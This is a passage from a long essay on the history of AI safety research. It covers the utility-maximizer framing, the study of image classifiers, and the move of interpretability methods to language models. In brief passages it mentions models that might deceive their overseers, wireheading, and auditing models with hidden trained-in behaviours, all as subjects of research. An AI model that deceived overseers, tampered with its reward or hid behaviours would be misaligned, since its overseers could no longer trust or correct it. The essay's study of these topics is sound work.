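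The first item on the list was connectionism, the view that knowledge is best stored in neural network weights rather than in symbols. Zhi-Xuan saw it in the field's emphasis on the interpretability, scalability and robustness of deep learning, and thought deep learning's recent success had encouraged it. Zhi-Xuan therefore included the kind of research that Olah and the robustness researchers did, and attributed it to a separate cause. The talk supports only the weakest version of the claim.

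*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) is closer to the middle version. It describes a "dominant practice" of representing human values as preferences and human rationality as the satisfaction of those preferences. This practice concerns how researchers model people and what they want AI systems to aim for. Studying curve detectors requires no theory of human preferences, so the paper could be right about most alignment research without applying to the work on classifiers.

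Hendrycks, who built several of the image benchmarks, complained that the alignment community had drawn its boundaries too narrowly, but he did not blame the theory of utility maximization for this. In 2021 he commented in the Alignment Newsletter on *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, a paper he had written that year with Carlini, Schulman and Steinhardt. He wrote that much useful safety research "does not need to be cast as a reinforcement learning problem", and that researchers could often study the relevant problems better outside the simple grid worlds and simulated robots then in common use. He also warned the community not to "sneer" at people who work on adversaries, and told it to stop "textbook territorialism". But he agreed that a failure that threatens human survival would probably require a competent agent that makes a series of decisions.

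Alex Turner (2024), in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, blames the theory more directly. He argues that the field is "partially founded on fundamentally confused ideas", among them the belief that reinforcement learning produces systems that seek reward. In a common family of training methods, when an agent takes action *a* in situation *s*, the program changes the agent's weights θ by

Δθ = η A ∇ log π(a | s)

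Here π(a | s) is the probability the network gave the action, η is a step size, and *A* is how much better the result was than expected. If *A* is 2 instead of 1, the weights move twice as far toward repeating the action, and if *A* is negative, they move away from it. So reward controls how strongly each experience changes the network. Turner argues that this procedure doesn't require the trained network to want reward, or even to represent it.

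Turner says that the mistaken belief led him to spend thousands of hours proving theorems about why optimal agents seek power, and that the field lost tens of thousands of hours to such errors. At 2,000 working hours a year, 20,000 hours is ten years of one person's work. That is a serious loss for a small field but far less than all of its work between 2015 and 2020, so Turner's estimate is consistent with the framing being a partial influence.

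Commenters disputed how widespread the confusion was. One had heard researchers describe reinforcement learning in roughly Turner's way since 2016. Others pointed out that some systems do search for the actions with the best expected results, as AlphaZero does when it looks ahead at possible moves. These objections limit how much wasted effort anyone can blame on the framing.

Turner also shows that the utility-maximizer framing did not always lead to an interest in reinforcement learning. He quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* made AI risk widely known. Because Bostrom thought of AI as a maximizer, he expected a sufficiently intelligent reinforcement learner to take control of its own reward signal, and he concluded that reinforcement learning looked unpromising.

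None of these critics says that the framing alone directed the field's attention. Shah's 2019 remark about a "pervasive assumption" concerned the literature on AI risk, and the people who wrote it did not always run experiments. The strongest claim, that the framing alone was responsible, is still worth testing because the reasons it fails help show what else influenced the field.

### The argument from image classifiers

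The case against the strongest version has three premises:

1. An image classifier has no reward, no goal and no actions in the world.
2. People who wanted to prevent catastrophes from advanced AI studied image classifiers for years.
3. If the utility-maximizer framing alone had directed their attention, they would have studied agents instead.

If all three are true, something else directed their attention too.

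A defender of the framing could reject the first premise by describing a classifier as a very simple agent whose only actions are its labels. Suppose that the utility *U* is 1 when the chosen label *a* matches the true label *y*, and 0 otherwise. The rule for maximizing expected utility is then to choose the *a* that maximizes

Σᵧ P(y | x) · U(a, y) = P(a | x)

On this description, every classifier that outputs its most probable label is a utility maximizer. Omohundro's chess robot resists being switched off because it could play more chess later if left on. But this formula doesn't include future outcomes, so switching a classifier off after one photograph doesn't lower its utility. If the framing is broad enough to include classifiers, it no longer implies the dangers that made people worry about maximizers, and it gives researchers no reason to study agents rather than classifiers.

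The second premise requires examples of people whose concern about advanced AI is well documented. Olah is the best one, and Hendrycks may be another. According to a series of posts he co-wrote in 2022, Hendrycks entered AI to reduce the risk of human extinction and similar disasters, on advice he received as a student. By the same account, he chose deep learning for his doctorate when most of the safety community was focused on reinforcement learning. This recollection was published after he had become known for safety research, but it describes a deliberate choice to work outside the community's main subject.

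Published papers probably understate how many robustness researchers worried about advanced AI. Hendrycks explained that he and his coauthors had avoided the term "AGI" and kept the risk of extinction implicit because many academics would have stopped reading. If other researchers did the same in earlier years, people who worried about advanced AI wrote some of the robustness papers that never mention it.

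Olah said that the beauty of neural networks moved him more than optimism about safety did. This matters for judging how much good the safety motive did, but it makes little difference to whether the utility-maximizer framing alone directed the field's attention. Olah was a safety researcher by 2016, so if curiosity drew him to vision networks, curiosity was one of the other influences on the field.

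The third premise is the weakest. Someone who feared utility maximizers might study classifiers for practice, because they are easier to examine. Christiano used research on classifiers in roughly this way. Turner asks how much interpretability research exists because people want to catch deceptive AI systems. In such cases the framing may have led researchers to classifiers indirectly.

That explanation does not fit Olah well, since his auditing plan assumed that models were not deceptive, and microscope AI was an alternative to building agents. The argument therefore succeeds against the strongest version of the claim, although it depends on only some of the people who published on classifiers.

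### Researchers from machine learning

One reply is that the people who studied vision came from machine learning, so the founders of the safety field had never directed their attention. Richard Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, gives this some support in *What just happened?* (2026), a series of posts on the history of AI alignment. He describes an early community that formed on mailing lists and blogs and later gathered on the forum LessWrong. Its members worked out ideas about superintelligence years before neural networks could do anything alarming. In the second part of the series, he dates a partial turn toward experiments to around the time of OpenAI's founding. He names "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" as an early step and describes Amodei, its lead author, as still new to the field.

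Christiano does not fit this division. He had been active on LessWrong since 2010 and wrote several papers on the mathematical theory of agents, according to Ngo. He knew the founders' ideas as well as almost anyone, but still looked to image classifiers for ways to improve worst-case performance. Hendrycks, too, had heard the case for reducing AI risk before he chose his subject.

The reply also narrows the meaning of "the field". Safety funders had begun to support work on classifiers in 2015, and by 2016 the newcomers were writing the field's best-known research agenda. Excluding these researchers because they did not think in terms of utility maximizers makes the claim true by definition.

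The utility-maximizer framing may well have been the main influence on the older forum community, even if it was not the main influence on the field as a whole. The researchers who spent years on vision mostly came from machine learning, and those who came from the forums mostly used their results.

### Classifiers as stand-ins for agents

Safety researchers who took an interest in classifiers often did so because of what the results might imply about agents. Hubinger, for example, adapted adversarial training to models that might deceive their overseers. Stuart Armstrong went further in his four-post series *If I were a well-intentioned AI* (2020) and treated a classifier as if it were an agent. The series describes how several alignment problems would look to an AI that means well but does not know exactly what people want, and in the first post that AI is an image classifier.

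Armstrong's example was the network that produced dumbbells with arms attached. His imaginary classifier treats its labeled photographs as examples of what people meant by "dumbbell" rather than as a definition. It divides the category into "metal with knobs" and "flexed arms". A photograph of a bare, flexed arm matches the second part but not the first, a sign that the picture differs from the training data. If the only choices are "dumbbell" and "spaceship", the classifier should output "dumbbell" with a warning. If its designers allow other outputs, it could instead report that the answer is unknown or request clarification about which part they care about.

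Adversarial examples are harder for the classifier. It might detect an unusual pattern of activity among its neurons when given the altered picture of a panda, but it has no way to determine whether people can also see the small changes and want the picture labeled a gibbon. More examples of what people consider an attack would help.

A commenter thought that Armstrong had given the classifier human common sense without admitting it. The commenter's reason was that dividing the pictures into a metal object and an arm, instead of a hand with a handle or hundreds of separate edges, requires some idea of what counts as a thing. Armstrong answered that the names were only for the reader, and that the classifier only had to detect when an image was unlike its training data.

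The next day, in *If I were a well-intentioned AI... II* (2020), Armstrong applied the same reasoning to an agent that has learned to walk through a maze to a red door. In its new maze, the only door is blue and the only red object is a window. The agent cannot tell from its training whether people wanted it to reach doors or red things. Suppose it assigns a probability of 0.6 to doors and 0.4 to red things, and reaching the right object is worth 1. Going only to the door has an expected value of 0.6, while visiting both objects is worth 1 in either case.

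The training also ended whenever the agent reached the red door, so the agent cannot tell whether the reward was for arriving or for staying. If the reward is for staying, visiting both is no longer enough. Over 100 turns, at 1 per turn and with the same probabilities, standing by the door has an expected value of 60. An agent that knew the right answer would earn 100, so it should be willing to pay up to 40 to ask. (The numbers are invented, but Armstrong also says that the agent should accept some cost to ask and that the amount depends on the probabilities.)

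For Armstrong, the main difference between a classifier and an agent is that an agent can change its surroundings. A classifier encounters a strange picture only when it is given one, whereas an agent searching for more reward can easily create a strange situation itself. He was still using images in this way in the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022). There he described photographs of smiling people with "happy" written on them and unsmiling people with "sad" written on them as a toy model of wireheading, in which an agent manipulates its reward signal instead of doing what the signal was supposed to measure. The written word corresponds to the signal and the smile to the real aim.

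Other writers made similar connections. Hendrycks argued that adversarial robustness matters because an agent may learn to exploit flaws in whatever model scores its behavior. In a forum discussion about asking an AI for "the faciest possible thing", one participant noted that an image generator set to its most typical output produces an ordinary human face. Another predicted that the image scored highest by a network trained to recognize faces would look at least as strange as a DeepDream image. This second participant thought the point was relevant to reinforcement learning, where some systems train one network to act and another to judge the actions.

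*Did the alignment community underestimate its power* (2026), a response to Ngo, suggests that DeepDream was the first experiment to support the older theory of AI risk. That theory predicted that an AI optimizing for its own goals would make the world unrecognizable. DeepDream is weak evidence for it, because a separate program did the optimizing and the network had no goals of its own. The experiment does show, more modestly, that pushing a learned measure to its extreme can produce bizarre results.

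These examples are good evidence that ideas about agents influenced how safety researchers interpreted work on classifiers, but much weaker evidence about why anyone did that work. The experiments that Armstrong and Christiano drew on already existed, and many came from people with no interest in utility maximizers. Work on classifiers also influenced ideas about agents. Armstrong took the idea of treating labels as evidence from *Inverse Reward Design*, a paper about agents, tried it on a classifier, and then applied the result to agents.

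### The size of the thread

Another reply is that the work on classifiers was too small, or was funded too late, to count as part of the field's attention. Most of Open Philanthropy's grants specifically for adversarial robustness did come after 2020. Likewise, in May 2025 only five of the 32 posts under LessWrong's *Adversarial Examples* tag dated from before 2021. These included Armstrong's post on the classifier and a 2019 issue of the Alignment Newsletter on whether real but imperceptible features cause adversarial examples.

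The tag is incomplete. It omits Hubinger's post on relaxed adversarial training, for instance, and people who published in *Distill* or at machine-learning conferences had little reason to post on LessWrong. Zhi-Xuan's list has a similar weakness because it relied on what the Alignment Newsletter and a related forum highlighted. Shah, who ran the newsletter, replied that its highlights reflected what he understood and considered important, and that a list based on the judgment of someone like Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor who also works on AI safety, would look very different.

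A low count could also have causes other than the utility-maximizer framing. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* describes an assumption that robustness would improve without special effort. Anyone who shared it had a good reason to work on other problems, whatever they thought about utility. The disdain that Hendrycks described could have discouraged people as well.

The number of safety researchers who worked on image classifiers matters to whether the utility-maximizer framing was the main influence on the field's attention. But even a small number would mean it wasn't the only influence, because the framing doesn't explain why they worked on classifiers.

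### Following mainstream deep learning

Safety researchers may have worked on whatever mainstream deep learning did best, which by 2015 was image recognition and games. This explanation fits Olah's stated wish to ground safety research in real machine learning.

The influence of mainstream machine learning could explain the attention to agents at least as well as the utility-maximizer framing does. In *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology* (2026), Ngo recalls that machine-learning researchers expected people to give an AI its goals by setting an agent's reward function, and that even a simple idea like giving an AI instructions in ordinary language did not fit their way of thinking. Turner guesses that the talk of maximizing reward began with control engineers in the 1950s, passed to reinforcement learning researchers, and reached Bostrom from them. If so, safety researchers may have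 taken part of the framing from mainstream machine learning.

Ngo's memories of DeepMind support this. He joined in 2018, when the few people there who thought seriously about general AI mostly believed it would need a body, at least a simulated one. One team spent a while building a huge virtual world called Gaia, where agents were supposed to become intelligent by hunting and eating each other. As far as Ngo knows, nothing came of it. He and two colleagues on the safety team worked on teaching agents in game-like environments to follow instructions. The company's theory of how to build intelligence is enough to explain that choice, whether or not anyone on the team thought of AI as a utility maximizer.

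In 2020, Zhi-Xuan and Shah both assumed that AI safety researchers were following mainstream AI research, but they disagreed about whether this was wise. Zhi-Xuan argued that the popularity of deep learning was a poor reason to rely on it, because scientists follow trends. Shah answered that a small field like AI safety should concentrate on the most successful approach and leave the search for alternatives to the much larger field of AI research.

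Neither explanation accounts for everything.

| What safety researchers did | Does the framing predict it? | Does following the mainstream predict it? |
|---|---|---|
| Some studied image classifiers | No | Yes |
| Some studied reinforcement learning agents | Yes | Yes |
| MIRI worked on the mathematics of idealized agents | Yes | No |
| Olah's team was still studying a 2014 network in 2020 | No | No |

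Because image classifiers were popular, Olah had such networks to examine. He and his colleagues spent years on one of them, InceptionV1, even though most machine-learning researchers had moved on from it by 2020. They stayed with it because their methods worked on it and they wanted to know how it worked.

Funders also influenced what the field worked on. Ngo remembers Open Philanthropy and others, including himself, pushing safety researchers hard to engage with mainstream machine learning concepts, and he now considers this a significant mistake. He thinks the field gave up too much of its original way of thinking, although he praises the early work of Olah's interpretability team at Anthropic. The ideas he wants to recover go well beyond utility maximization, so his history is only indirect evidence about the framing. Still, his complaint that the founders' ideas lost influence is hard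 to reconcile with the claim that one of those ideas kept control of the field's attention.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Counting papers would be a start. Someone could classify safety papers and ordinary machine-learning papers from each year by subject, and compute

(agents' share of safety papers) / (agents' share of all machine-learning papers)

If safety researchers simply followed the mainstream, the share of safety papers about agents, divided by the share of all papers about agents, should be close to 1. If those shares were 40% and 10%, the ratio would be 4, and something must have pushed safety researchers toward agents. It could have been the utility-maximizer framing, but it could also have been their workplaces, since many worked at laboratories that specialized in reinforcement learning. A fairer test would compare safety researchers with their colleagues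 at the same laboratory.

Rejected applications to the Future of Life Institute's 2015 grant program would help with the same problem. If reviewers scored proposals about agents higher than equally good proposals about classifiers, and cited maximizers as the reason, that would be direct evidence that the framing influenced what people could get funding to study. Dated emails and planning documents would also be more reliable than memories written down years later or published papers, where Hendrycks carefully avoided mentioning extinction.

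Capable language models provide another test of the two explanations. A model trained only to predict text is not an agent, so researchers who cared only about utility maximizers should have kept working on agents, while those who followed mainstream machine learning should have switched to language models. Many did switch. OpenAI's work on learning from human feedback started with agents in toy environments and soon moved to language models. Hendrycks took about a year after GPT-3 to rethink his list of open problems, and one AI professor remembers research on the safety of current systems surging from 2020, when that research became commercially useful. This favors the mainstream explanation, but the test works only for a few years, because both explanations predicted that safety researchers would study language models once companies began to turn them into agents.

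## What language-model interpretability took from vision

After 2020, several researchers who had studied InceptionV1 turned to language models, which predict the next token (a word or word fragment) in a text. They continued to read weights as algorithms, but feature visualization was much harder to adapt. Researchers still disagree about whether single neurons are worth studying.

### Multimodal neurons in CLIP

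OpenAI's CLIP, released in 2021, was an intermediate case because it handles both pictures and words. It pairs an image network with a text network, and OpenAI trained the two together on about 400 million captioned pictures from the internet. The image network turns a picture into a vector *u*, and the text network turns a caption into a vector *v*. Training raises their cosine similarity,

(u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

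when the caption belongs to the picture, and lowers it otherwise. To use CLIP as a classifier, someone writes a caption for each possible label, such as "a photo of a dog", and takes the best match.

In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), Goh, Cammarata, Olah and others examined CLIP's image network with the methods they had used on InceptionV1. One neuron responded to photographs of spiders, the written word "spider" and the comic-book hero Spider-Man. These look so different that the neuron seemed to respond to a subject rather than a shape or texture. Feature visualization still worked because the input was an image, but one optimized picture could not show such different things clearly. The team therefore made several pictures for each neuron, adding a term to the objective that favored one kind of image at a time, such as faces or lettering.

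CLIP's sensitivity to written words made it easy to fool. It classified an apple with a paper label reading "iPod" as an iPod.

Cammarata now traces the idea of recursive generalization to a little-noticed subsection of this study. In one of Cammarata's examples, a neuron that detects "iy" grows to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last would probably call the neuron polysemantic. The number of meanings a neuron has thus depends partly on which connections a researcher notices, and this problem came up again with language models.

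### Reading the weights of a transformer

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues at Anthropic pointed to the circuits project on vision models in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), and wrote that nobody had yet attempted anything comparable for transformers, the architecture of nearly all large language models. The group included Olah, Brown and Olsson, who had all worked on image classifiers.

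Like the vision team, Elhage and colleagues wanted to recover readable algorithms from weights. The vision team had studied an existing network that had won a competition, but Elhage and colleagues started with the simplest transformers they could build. These had at most two layers and only attention blocks, one of the two kinds of block in an ordinary transformer. GPT-3, by comparison, has 96 layers and both kinds.

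A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Each layer reads the list and adds to it:

r_new = r_old + a + m

Here *a* comes from the attention block and *m* from the other kind of block, the multilayer perceptron or MLP. Residual vision networks add to their input in the same way. What Elhage and colleagues contributed was to treat the stream as a communication channel that any layer can write to and any later layer can read from. If one component writes with weights *W_out* and a later one reads with weights *W_in*, the product

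W_in W_out

describes the connection between them, even when many layers lie in between. Circuits researchers had multiplied weights in much the same way to draw the 5×5 grids for curve detectors, but they had to ignore a ReLU between the two steps. No ReLU acts on the residual stream, so in a transformer the product is exact apart from a normalization step.

Attention heads, the parts that make up an attention block, had no counterpart in InceptionV1. A convolutional filter always combines the same relative positions, whereas an attention head selects earlier tokens by their content. For the token at position *j*, it computes a weight for every position *k* up to that point,

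A_jk = softmax over k of (r_j · W_QK r_k),

leaving aside a scaling constant, and then adds this to the stream at *j*:

Σₖ A_jk W_OV r_k

The matrix *W_QK* determines which positions an attention head attends to, and *W_OV* determines what it copies from them. Researchers can study the two matrices separately, much as they studied separate pathways in the dog-head circuit.

The best-known result is the induction head, which continues repeated text. Suppose a story mentions "Marlowe", split into the tokens "Mar" and "lowe", and "Mar" appears again a page later. A head in the first layer has already recorded, at the position of "lowe", that "Mar" came before it. At the new "Mar", a head in the second layer attends to the position with that record and raises the probability of "lowe" as the next token. The second head depends on the first head's record, and Elhage and colleagues found induction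 heads only in models with at least two attention layers. In these small models, the heads could explain in-context learning, the ability to use earlier text to predict what follows.

The residual stream also made researchers reconsider what to count as a unit. In InceptionV1, a ReLU acts on each channel separately, which encourages features to line up with channels. Nothing acts on single entries of the residual stream, so rotating the stream and adjusting the weights to match would not change what a transformer computes. The 2020 claim that features are directions therefore transferred better than the practice of studying neurons one by one. A note in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online series on interpretability, argues that even discovering features with several dimensions would require few changes to this work, but that researchers would have to start over if representations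 did not behave linearly at all.

The small transformers had no MLP blocks, which contain neurons much like those in a vision network. This mattered because, as Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) later explained in *Towards Monosemanticity*, researchers could rewrite a one-layer attention-only model so that its hidden states dropped out of the equations, but they couldn't do so once the model had even one MLP block with a ReLU. They called the one-layer model with an MLP block perhaps the simplest language model "we profoundly don't understand".

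### Optimizing text for a neuron

Feature visualization changes an image in tiny steps, and the result of each step is still an image. Text can't be changed this way. A transformer looks up each token in a table of perhaps 50,000 vectors, called embeddings. A program can compute how a neuron's activation changes with the numbers in an embedding, but if it moves the embedding of "cat" a little along that gradient, the new vector doesn't correspond to any token.

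Replacing the optimized vector with a real token can lose much of the activation gained by optimizing. For the linear neuron with weights (3, 4), the best activation falls from 5 to 3 if the only tokens lie at (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Trying every text isn't possible either, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ passages of 20 tokens.

One remedy uses the gradient to choose which tokens to swap. Replacing a token with embedding *e* by one with embedding *e′* changes the activation by approximately

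(e′ − e) · ∇a

The program ranks the possible replacements by this estimate, runs the model on the most promising ones and keeps the best. It has to run the model because a swap is a large jump, over which a linear estimate may be badly wrong. *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models* (2024) combined such swaps with a penalty on unlikely text *t*, and maximized

a(t) − λ × (average surprise of the tokens in t),

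where a token's surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. This is the objective from image optimization with a different penalty. Searches without one tend to end in strings of unrelated fragments, a textual equivalent of the high-frequency noise in images.

Most researchers instead looked up the passages that activate a neuron most. They may have lost little, because in the experiments with people, photographs from the dataset had helped more than optimized images. But explanations of a neuron change with the dataset, which Shone and Dunlap list among the reasons researchers moved away from neurons.

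By 2026 AI agents could do much of the searching. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had agents experiment on single neurons of an open language model and describe them in words. A model could use these descriptions to write text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. Such text again serves part of the purpose of feature visualization. It tests whether a description is right, just as researchers had used drawn curves to test the account of curve detectors.

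### Several features in two dimensions

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) developed a general theory from an observation in InceptionV1, where a car feature seemed to spread over dog neurons. The paper examined when a network would store more features than it has dimensions. A case with three features in two dimensions illustrates the main idea.

Place the three features at 120 degrees to one another:

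d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

The network stores x, the sum of the directions of all active features, and estimates feature *i* as max(0, dᵢ · x). If only the first feature is active, with a strength of 1, the three products are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The ReLU sets the negative products to zero, so the network recovers all three values exactly. If the first two features are active together, the estimate for each is 0.5, which gives a squared error of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. If all three are active, their directions cancel, so every estimate is zero and the squared error is 3.

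Suppose each feature is active with probability *p*, independently of the others. The average error is then 1.5p² + 1.5p³. Giving two features a dimension each and ignoring the third instead produces an error of 1 whenever the third is active, or *p* on average.

| How often each feature is active | Error with three features stored | Error with one ignored |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.004 | 0.05 |
| 20% | 0.07 | 0.20 |
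| 50% | 0.56 | 0.50 |

Sharing is much better for rare features and slightly worse for common ones. This is why the theory emphasizes sparsity, meaning that each feature is absent from most inputs.

*Toy Models of Superposition* trained small networks to compress a list of features *f* and reconstruct it as

f′ = ReLU(WᵀWf + b),

with a loss equal to the squared error, weighted by each feature's importance. With five features and two dimensions, the network kept only the two most important when every feature was always present. When each was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged as two opposite pairs. At 90% it kept all five and placed them at the corners of a pentagon. Neighboring corners overlap by 0.31, and a negative constant *b* removes the false readings that this produces.

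These experiments proved that gradient descent can produce superposition. But the networks were trained only to store and recover features, so the result didn't establish that InceptionV1 or a language model works the same way.

### Sparse autoencoders

If a layer holds more features than neurons (superposition), researchers need a way to separate them. Anthropic first tried to prevent the mixing with an activation function called SoLU. It made more neurons readable, but restoring performance took an extra normalization step, which may have let superposition return through small activations.

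Bricken and colleagues gave up on such changes for a different reason. They found that neurons can have several meanings even without superposition. Their explanation uses a model with one neuron, either on or off, and four features that never occur together, each predicting a different next token. If the neuron responds only to feature A, the model predicts perfectly when A is present and guesses among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron responds to both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69, so training favors the neuron with two meanings.

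They turned to sparse autoencoders, the tool Gorton later used on InceptionV1. For activations *x*, the autoencoder first computes the strength of each feature,

f(x) = ReLU(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e),

and then adds up the features' directions, weighted by these strengths, to reconstruct the activations as *x̂*. Training minimizes

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x)

The second term penalizes active features in proportion to their strength. With λ = 0.2, a description that uses two features of strength 1 and 0.5 and leaves a squared error of 0.05 has a loss of 0.35. A perfect description that uses five features of strength 0.5 has a loss of 0.5, so training favors the one with fewer features. The penalty also biases the strengths downward. If a single feature of length 1 has a true strength of 1, the loss is lowest when the autoencoder gives it a strength of 0.9.

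Bricken and colleagues applied the method to a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. They trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 features on 8 billion samples of neuron activations, and closely studied one with 4,096 features. One of the 512 neurons responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. As Cammarata recounts, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 on the paper's interpretability scale because the rater could form no hypothesis about it. The typical autoencoder feature, by contrast, was interpretable. Bricken and colleagues also found similar features in different models, which gave some support to the 2020 claim of universality. They left open whether models are really composed of features or features are only a convenient description.

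In 2024 Anthropic extended the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, and extracted up to 34 million features. One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it, much like a multimodal neuron in CLIP. When the researchers kept this feature highly active, the model brought up the bridge whatever the subject.

Features can be readable without giving a faithful account of the model. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing a layer's activations with an autoencoder's reconstruction usually lowered performance to that of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the original computing power. Many papers hid this by reporting the loss on a linear scale, because a rise from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0. Neel Nanda agreed in general but replied that the conversion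 to computing power was difficult because researchers rarely have the right scaling curve for a model. Later tests on networks with random weights showed that researchers often cannot tell from the usual summary scores whether an autoencoder has found anything complex that the network learned.

### Circuit tracing

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic researchers used learned features to look for circuits again. They used transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict an MLP block's output *m* from its input. Their version trained all layers together, so a feature could contribute to the predicted output *m̂* of its own layer and of every later one. Its loss has the familiar form, summed over the layers *l*:

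Σ_l ‖m_l − m̂_l‖² + λ × (a penalty on active features)

Replacing the MLP blocks with the transcoder and holding the attention weights at their values for one prompt makes the connections between features linear. Researchers can then calculate how much each feature contributes to the next and draw these contributions as a graph. When the model was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it activated features for Texas, which led to the answer "Austin". Replacing the Texas features with those of another state changed the answer to that state's capital.

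An attribution graph is still a set of features and the weights between them, as in the 2020 definition of a circuit, but it explains the model's answer to only one prompt, whereas the weights into a curve detector are the same for every photograph. The graphs also include error terms for whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the team used 30 million features, and the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

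### The return to neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, asked whether circuits really need learned features. They gave Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the verb has to agree with the athlete and not with the managers. They ranked neurons by

attribution = Δv · ∂m/∂v,

where Δ*v* is how much the neuron's activation changes when the subject changes from singular to plural, and *m* is the model's preference for the right verb form over the wrong one. This is close to the attribution formula in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, with a change in activation instead of the activation itself.

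To test a circuit, they replaced the activation of every neuron outside it with its average and measured

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(model) − m(nothing))

If the full model prefers the right verb by 4, the circuit alone by 3.6, and the model with everything averaged by 0, faithfulness is 0.9. A second test was whether removing the circuit destroyed the preference. About 200 of Llama 3.1 8B's roughly 459,000 MLP neurons came close to a perfect score on both tests. A circuit made of autoencoder features needed about as many units.

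Arora and colleagues traced the earlier poor results for neurons to two choices researchers had made. First, most had examined the output of an MLP block, where the neurons' contributions are already mixed, instead of the activations inside it. Measuring inside the block made circuits about 100 times smaller. The second choice was how to compute the gradient, and a better method closed the remaining gap. They also found a circuit for the city-to-capital task in which small groups of neurons map a city to its state, and steering those neurons changed the model's answer. These are narrow tasks, and a small circuit can still consist of neurons that nobody understands.

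Cammarata's essay, published in October, dealt with whether people can understand them. In Qwen3-32B, another open model, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of neuron "poles" have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs, while 2–4% are not yet understood. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation. In many current language models a neuron computes

a = SiLU(g) · u,

where *g* and *u* are two weighted sums of the input and SiLU is a smooth relative of the ReLU. Because *u* can be negative, so can *a*. The neurons of InceptionV1 were never negative and had only one pole each. A language-model neuron with one meaning for positive activations and an unrelated one for negative activations would count as two clean poles, so the 90% is more generous than it first sounds. Cammarata also warns that it depends on how researchers treat weak activations and what they consider one thing.

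Tigges, Cammarata and others then studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to only a few of its many groups of neurons. Removing the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the selected groups raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single role or one that mattered far more than the rest. Given a neuron's description, a model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is an easy test, like telling apart photographs from opposite ends of a channel's range. In a harder test, activations simulated from the description repaired 73% of the repairable damage caused by removing the neuron.

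inneratom-ai repeated the test of weak activations on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The model that Tigges and colleagues tested also has a shared group of neurons that handles every token, which they had left intact. Counting that group, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons, not 7.8%. These results are compatible with readable neurons. They do mean that a full account of one prediction has more parts in a larger model, even if each part is clear. Bushnaq's warning about linear scales applies here too, since even a small percentage rise in loss can correspond to a large amount of training.

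Shone and Dunlap, at Anthropic, looked at what a neuron adds to the residual stream as well as what activates it. One neuron in a Llama model activates for the fourth Gospel and for the password-cracking program John the Ripper, and in both cases it promotes the token "John". Judged by its activations alone, it would look like a textbook polysemantic neuron, and an automated description of those activations did not mention the name. Across the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. However, making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, though most of these represented related concepts.

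The neurons also had practical uses. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that selected neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labeled examples. But the neurons worked about as well as trained methods for steering a model's behavior, and they helped an auditor find behaviors that someone had hidden in a model by further training. Olah's team had played a similar auditing game with image classifiers.

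### Neurons in 2020 and 2026

In 2020, Olah and colleagues claimed that the typical neuron is understandable. By 2023, that looked wrong for language models. The median neuron score in *Towards Monosemanticity* was 0, and an automated project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Later results make the 2020 claim look much better, although their criteria are different. Researchers now concentrate on strong activations, which were also the easy part in the study of curve detector 3b:379. They can also ask AI agents to run many more experiments than the vision team could do by hand.

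The 2020 explanation for polysemantic neurons has held up less well. Cammarata says that the car circuit was the only example the team showed, the only one Cammarata ever saw and, to Cammarata's knowledge, the only one anyone has published. Cammarata also says that no later neuron recovers the car from the dog neurons. According to Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, Cammarata now thinks the cat-and-car neuron responded to a V shape that cats and cars share. In 2020 the team treated its separate optimized images of cats and cars as evidence against such a shared property, so someone should test the V shape directly, for example with drawings.

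In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where there is much more need for compression, but not among MLP neurons. If it occurred everywhere, the interference would create too much noise, and correcting the errors would probably not be worthwhile. On this view, the mathematics of *Toy Models of Superposition* could describe transformers correctly even if it was the wrong explanation for neurons.

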